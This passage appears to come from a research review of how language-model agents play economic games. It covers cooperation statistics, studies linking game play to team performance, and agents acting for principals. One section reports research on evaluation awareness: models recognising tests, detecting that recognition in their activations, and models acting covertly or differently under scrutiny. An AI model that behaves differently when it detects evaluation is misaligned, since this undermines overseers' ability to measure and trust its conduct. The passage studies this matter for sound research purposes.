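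Han and colleagues calculated their uncertainty from whole games and Ye and colleagues from whole runs, so neither counted ten related rounds as ten independent decisions. But neither method includes the uncertainty from using one particular story. It is also harder to generalize to all language models because models from one company tend to behave alike. In Affonso's data, the developer predicted cooperation better than a model's size or generation did, so the 25 models provide fewer than 25 independent cases.

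### Matching averages without matching individuals

In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used language models to repeat a large experiment in which people on a network played a prisoner's dilemma with all their neighbors. They tried nine models and chose a version of Llama 4 for the main comparison because its average cooperation was closest to the human players'. Its cooperation fell at first and then leveled off, as in the human experiment. The table gives the average cooperation rate and, in parentheses, the standard deviation between players.

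| Network | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Four neighbors each | 37% (17 points) | 29% (7 points) |
| Two to 16 neighbors each | 41% (16 points) | 31% (15 points) |
| Four neighbors each, reshuffled every round | 29% (21 points) | 24% (5 points) |
| Two to 16 neighbors each, reshuffled every round | 32% (21 points) | 36% (9 points) |

In three of the four conditions, copies of the model differed from one another much less than people did, and some of that variation must be chance. Over 50 rounds, the cooperation rates of identical players who each cooperated at random 29 percent of the time would have a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. The copies also reacted differently than people did to what their neighbors had just done. Replacing a fifth of the copies with players who chose at random brought the results closer to the human data in some respects, but this mismatch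 remained.

Raising a language model's temperature doesn't make it play a repeated public-goods game the way people do. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested 360 combinations of model size, temperature and other settings in the Qwen 2.5 family. Higher temperatures made first contributions more varied, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose over the rounds, whereas people's decline. Bin Tareaf similarly found that first-round contributions were close to the human average in 8 of 11 models, but final-round contributions were close in none.

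An average can be just as misleading about an agent that nobody expects to resemble a person. Suppose one agent cooperates only with partners who cooperated in the previous round, and another cooperates at random half the time. If half of their partners are cooperative, both agents will cooperate about 50 percent of the time. Against a partner who always defects, the first soon stops cooperating, while the second keeps cooperating at a loss in about half the rounds.

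Researchers also cannot assume that a pattern in small models holds for large ones. Teo's small Qwen models did not contribute less in a public-goods game when the prompt announced the final round, whereas Gemini 3 Pro always defected in the final round of Affonso's prisoner's dilemmas. The games were different, but a company that used the small models to predict the large one would have expected it to keep cooperating to the end.

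## Test awareness and prediction in AI agents

People in laboratory games know that a researcher is recording their choices, which may account for some of their generosity. A language model does not risk losing its neighbors' goodwill or future invitations, but its answers may still change when a prompt looks like a test. Researchers call a model's recognition of a test *evaluation awareness*. The term covers both a model's statements about being tested and signs of this recognition that researchers can detect in its internal calculations. It does not imply that the model is conscious.

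### How researchers detect evaluation awareness

Researchers can ask a model whether it was being tested, search its written reasoning for remarks about a test, or look for a signal in its *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. These measures often disagree. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite results from the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 seemed more aware of tests than Opus 4.5 by the first measure but less aware by the second. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned a test unprompted in its reasoning only 2.3 percent of the time, compared with 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5.

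Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models whose weights anyone can download. At least 93.9 percent of each model's replies to an honesty test showed no sign of test awareness. Yet for every model, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations could separate test prompts from real conversations. The classifier's scores hardly predicted which replies would mention a test.

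An internal signal does not prove recognition either, because test prompts also differ from conversations in layout and subject. Donnelly and colleagues checked several methods of detecting recognition from internal signals by training a model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognized a test. None of the methods reliably predicted when the sign would appear.

Layout also explains part of models' success when researchers ask them directly whether a transcript is a test. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, had 37 open-weight models classify transcripts as tests or ordinary use. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test 71 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. On prompts where exam-like formatting no longer indicated a test, the best score fell to 62 percent,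 and some of the better models fell to about chance.

### Does awareness change behavior?

Nayan and colleagues also sent 200 harmful requests to 35 models. On average, the models complied with 18.0 percent of the original requests, 13.2 percent when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2 percent when told that the situation was real. The drop with a grader resembles an effect of scrutiny on people, but telling the models that the situation was real reduced compliance about as much. Caution about real harm may therefore explain as much as caution about being graded.

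Other evidence is mixed. Donnelly and colleagues cite an experiment by Schoen and others in which adding or removing reasoning about a test changed how often models acted covertly. They also cite one by Knecht and others in which similar changes had little or no effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Some evaluators already treat awareness as a serious problem. Heidari and colleagues mention one that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

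None of these experiments measured choices in economic games. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (Covas, 2026) is the nearest counterpart to an observer experiment. In it, groups of conversing models were given descriptions of different kinds of monitoring. The models wrote more formally when told that human researchers were monitoring them, and an automated auditor had a smaller effect. The study measured language, so it does not show whether a model would give away more money if told it was being observed.

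### Recognizable games and perceived expectations

Standard economic games are probably easier to recognize as tests than most tasks, because players are numbered rather than named, payoffs are round numbers, and the researcher requires answers in a fixed format. Donnelly and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-27B before training it to use the section sign. The model wrote that an item looked like a test question for 34.5 percent of items on a multiple-choice knowledge exam, but for only 4 percent of items on a test of following written instructions.

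Even in a natural field experiment, where the game is part of ordinary use, an AI agent might sometimes treat the situation as a test. The same model's reasoning mentioned a possible evaluation in 9.5 percent of conversations taken from real users, perhaps because some of those users were testing the chatbot's limits.

Naming the experiment in the prompt can also change the result. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that in 41,904 trials of classic psychology experiments with language models, some effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. Leaving out the name may not prevent this, because a model could identify a dictator game from its rules.

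Researchers could adapt de Quidt and colleagues' bounding method to measure how much a model's choices depend on perceived expectations, though this is not an established test for language models. In a dictator game, the researcher would tell the model in some runs that she expects larger gifts than usual, and in others that she expects smaller ones. If the model gave 47 percent of the money in the first case and 36 percent in the second, its gift without any perceived expectation would lie between the two, provided the method's assumptions hold. Each run can start with no memory of the others, so the model cannot be trying to stay consistent with an earlier answer.

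These assumptions are less secure for AI models than for people. Developers train models to follow instructions, so a strong request could move gifts from nothing to everything, making the interval too wide to be informative. A model's behavior may also shift in the wrong direction. In Han and colleagues' prisoner's dilemmas, models told "You are cooperative" sometimes cooperated less than models told "You are selfish". A researcher would have to check the direction of the response for each model and game before interpreting the interval.

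### Forty-one models in games and in teams

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) is the most direct test of whether games predict an AI agent's later performance. The researchers had 41 open-weight models play six group games, usually with two groups of five players, and then write scientific reports as teams of agents.

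In the weakest-link game, everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort anyone chooses. In the common-pool game, players take tokens from a shared pool, and the experimenter triples what remains and divides it equally. In a second version, players can pay to fine members of their own group. In the collective-risk game, players must together contribute enough to avoid a 50 percent chance of losing all their savings. Players in the O-Ring game withdraw resources from a shared pool to improve their own work, and the quality of each member's work multiplies that of the others. The last game is a public-goods game with one account for the player's group and another for everyone.

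For the reports, four teams of two or three agents took turns preparing data, building a model, evaluating it and writing up the results. They analyzed artificial datasets, for example on animal populations or faulty sensors, so the researchers knew the right answers. All the teams in a project shared a computing budget of 50 cents to $10. GPT-5.4-mini, a language model not among the 41, rated the reports.

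Kumar and colleagues ran 17,388 projects under 3,473 combinations of model and conditions. The table gives the difference in a report's score (out of 100) associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each game behavior, with 95 percent intervals in parentheses. The estimates adjust for the other games, the project's conditions, the model's size, whether it reasons before answering, and its scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following.

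| Behavior in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More effort, weakest-link | +1.9 (0.8 to 3.0) | −3.9 (−6.5 to −1.3) | −9.6 (−14.6 to −4.5) |
| More contributed, collective-risk | +0.2 (0.1 to 0.3) | +1.3 (1.0 to 1.5) | −2.3 (−2.7 to −1.9) |
| More withdrawn, O-Ring | −2.3 (−2.8 to −1.7) | −16.2 (−17.6 to −14.8) | −23.2 (−25.4 to −21.0) |
| More taken, common pool | −6.5 (−8.2 to −4.7) | +65.1 (59.7 to 70.5) | +4.3 (−4.1 to 13.0) |
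| More taken, common pool with fines | +2.0 (0.1 to 3.9) | −52.0 (−57.8 to −46.4) | +31.1 (19.9 to 41.9) |
| More contributed to group, public goods | −5.2 (−7.0 to −3.4) | +15.1 (10.8 to 19.4) | −26.8 (−34.2 to −19.5) |

The estimates support the conclusion that play in the games is related to the reports in some way, which is narrower than Kumar and colleagues' conclusion that cooperative profiles robustly predict how well the teams perform. Models that contributed more in the public-goods game wrote less accurate and less complete reports, the opposite of what someone using the game to find good teammates would expect. Only O-Ring withdrawals were related to all three outcomes in the same direction.

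It is unclear whether a low O-Ring withdrawal is cooperative. If all ten players withdraw *w* units each, each group produces

$$1000\left(1 - \frac{w}{20}\right)\left(\frac{w}{10}\right)^5,$$

and everyone receives 20 points if both groups produce at least 50. Withdrawing 5 units each produces only 23, so everyone pays 5 and receives nothing. Withdrawing 6 produces 54 and leaves each player with 14 points, while withdrawing 10 leaves each with 10. A player who withdraws less is saving resources for the group if she starts above 6, but below 6 she is failing to do her share. The negative coefficients could reflect either kind of difference between models.

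The common-pool estimates are also hard to interpret. Taking one standard deviation more predicts quality 65 points higher in one version and 52 points lower in the other, although the two versions are nearly the same game. For a model that takes one standard deviation more in both, predicted quality is only 13 points higher. Large opposite estimates often arise when two measures are so closely related that their effects are hard to separate. When Kumar and colleagues estimated the game behavior first and its relation to the reports afterwards, the estimates shrank to 42 and −26.

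### How strong is the evidence for prediction?

The intervals in the table are probably too narrow, because the regression treats the 3,473 combinations as independent although they come from only 41 models, about 85 from each. If unmeasured differences between models accounted for a tenth of the unexplained variation, the correct intervals would be about three times as wide. The intervals for the O-Ring results would still exclude zero, but the interval for the link between weakest-link effort and accuracy would include it.

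General ability could still explain the results after the adjustments. A model that is good at using software tools, for example, might also be better at working out the best move in a game. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this problem and describe their results as predictive associations, not as effects of cooperation.

The reports also differ from the outcomes used in studies of people, such as donations or the choice of fishing nets. All the agents in a project worked toward the same report, so none of them could gain by letting the others do the work. The shared budget was meant to create tension between teams, but neither its size nor hiding it from the agents had a detectable relation to any of the scores. Good reports therefore show that a team worked well, but not that its members gave up anything to help one another.

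Both tasks also came from the same laboratory, and neither involved real users, so the study is closer to comparing two experiments than to comparing an experiment with real-world behavior. Its coefficients are not comparable to the average correlation of 0.14 for people, because each one adjusts for the other games and for ability.

The game prompts did little to hide their purpose. Most began with the game's name, and the one for the weakest-link game explained that everyone would do best by choosing the highest effort. An alternative version dropped the formal style but told the model it was in a "group decision-making study". Average cooperation was nearly the same with both versions, which is some evidence against an effect of surface wording. But a model could have recognized either version as an experiment.

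If the association holds up, games could be a quick way to screen models. Running all six once takes about a minute and a half, while a single scientific project takes over ten minutes. A stronger test would fit the regression to eleven of the twelve model families and then predict the reports of the twelfth, which is harder than describing families already in the data.

### Free riding by reasoning models

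Studies disagree about whether models that reason before answering cooperate less. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that they become free riders in public-goods games. Kumar and colleagues found no such difference on average across their six games. On a scale from 0 (the best outcome for the group) to 1 (the selfish outcome), reasoning models scored 0.02 higher than other models, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.11. That interval does not rule out a moderate tendency to free ride, and the average could hide a difference confined to one game.

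*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that all six models tested always defected in games played once, whether or not they reasoned first. If every model defects, researchers cannot use the game to rank them or to predict which ones will cooperate elsewhere.

The same models cooperated under other rules. Contracts that attach payments to particular actions and a mediator that plays for everyone who delegates to it were the most effective. Repeating the game also helped, but much less when partners kept changing. As with Ethiopia's forest groups, judging the models requires considering the rules they act under. A company choosing an agent for repeated work under contracts would learn little from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

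### Playing on someone else's behalf

A human dictator may give away $5 of her own money, but an AI agent that makes the same choice spends the money of its *principal*, the person it acts for. The agent's choice may reflect the principal's instructions, the model's training, or both, and people may judge it by a different norm from the one they apply to a human dictator.

*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) measured those norms with Krupka and Weber's rating method. Its 2,658 participants came from representative samples in the UK and the US. In the first experiment, British participants rated every way of dividing £10 in a dictator game. Some rated the divisions as choices by a human dictator, and others as choices by a language model to which a person had delegated the decision.

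Participants rated the equal split as most appropriate whether a human or an AI model chose it. But they rated eight of the eleven splits as less appropriate when the AI model chose them. The equal split's rating fell by 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the rating for giving the recipient nothing fell by only 0.10. In Krupka and Weber's model, only differences between ratings affect which split someone chooses, so these norms give an AI agent no stronger reason than a human dictator has to split equally instead of keeping everything. Participants may have partly disapproved of delegating the decision at all.

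In the second experiment, Americans rated how appropriate it is to reject an offer in the ultimatum game. They considered it more appropriate to reject an offer of more than half when it came from a model rather than a person, by 0.12 to 0.17 points, but this was not so for low offers. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that a model's offer of more than half seems unfair to its principal. Participants had no clear objection to a model rejecting offers on someone's behalf.

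These are ratings of imagined behavior, and people may act differently when money is at stake. Niszczota and Antoniou cite a 2025 study by Borthakur and colleagues in which participants were *more* likely to reject low offers from an AI agent than from a person, and less likely to reject high ones. That study used repeated games, which may explain some of the difference.

Researchers testing an agent should therefore tell it whom it is playing for and what that person wants. They could give several models the same set of instructions from imaginary users, such as "get me the best deal" and "be fair to both of us". If the offers depended mainly on the instructions rather than the model, a game without a user would be a poor guide to what the agents do for real users.

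### Which lessons from people carry over

| Lesson from experiments with people | Does it apply to language models? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scrutiny can change choices | Changes form: a model has no social life to protect, but can respond to signs of a test | Nayan and colleagues found more caution under both "graded" and "real" framings. The evidence comes from safety tests, not economic games. |
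| Participants may do what they think the experimenter wants | Probably carries over, though the direction is less predictable | Han and colleagues changed cooperation by describing the model as cooperative or selfish. Bounds on perceived expectations remain a proposal. |
| Higher stakes can change choices | Changes form: the payoffs are usually only numbers in a prompt | Multiplying all the payoffs changed cooperation in Han's experiments, possibly because of the number format. |
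| Volunteers may differ from other people | Lapses for volunteering, but the researcher's choice of models can bias results | Affonso notes that earlier studies typically tested three to seven models from one or two developers. Kumar and colleagues left out the leading commercial models. |
| Wording can change play even when payoffs stay the same | Carries over | Dong and colleagues found that the link between payoffs and choices varied with the description, especially in social games. |
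| Noisy measures predict poorly | Changes form: repeated runs remove random noise, but not differences between prompts or versions | About 20 runs gave Kumar stable averages for one prompt. *From Prompts to Constructs* warns that developers may update a model unannounced between two rounds of testing. |
| The direction of an effect is safer to generalize than its size | Carries over only weakly, because directions often differ between models | Larger penalties raised cooperation in some of Han's models and lowered it in others. |
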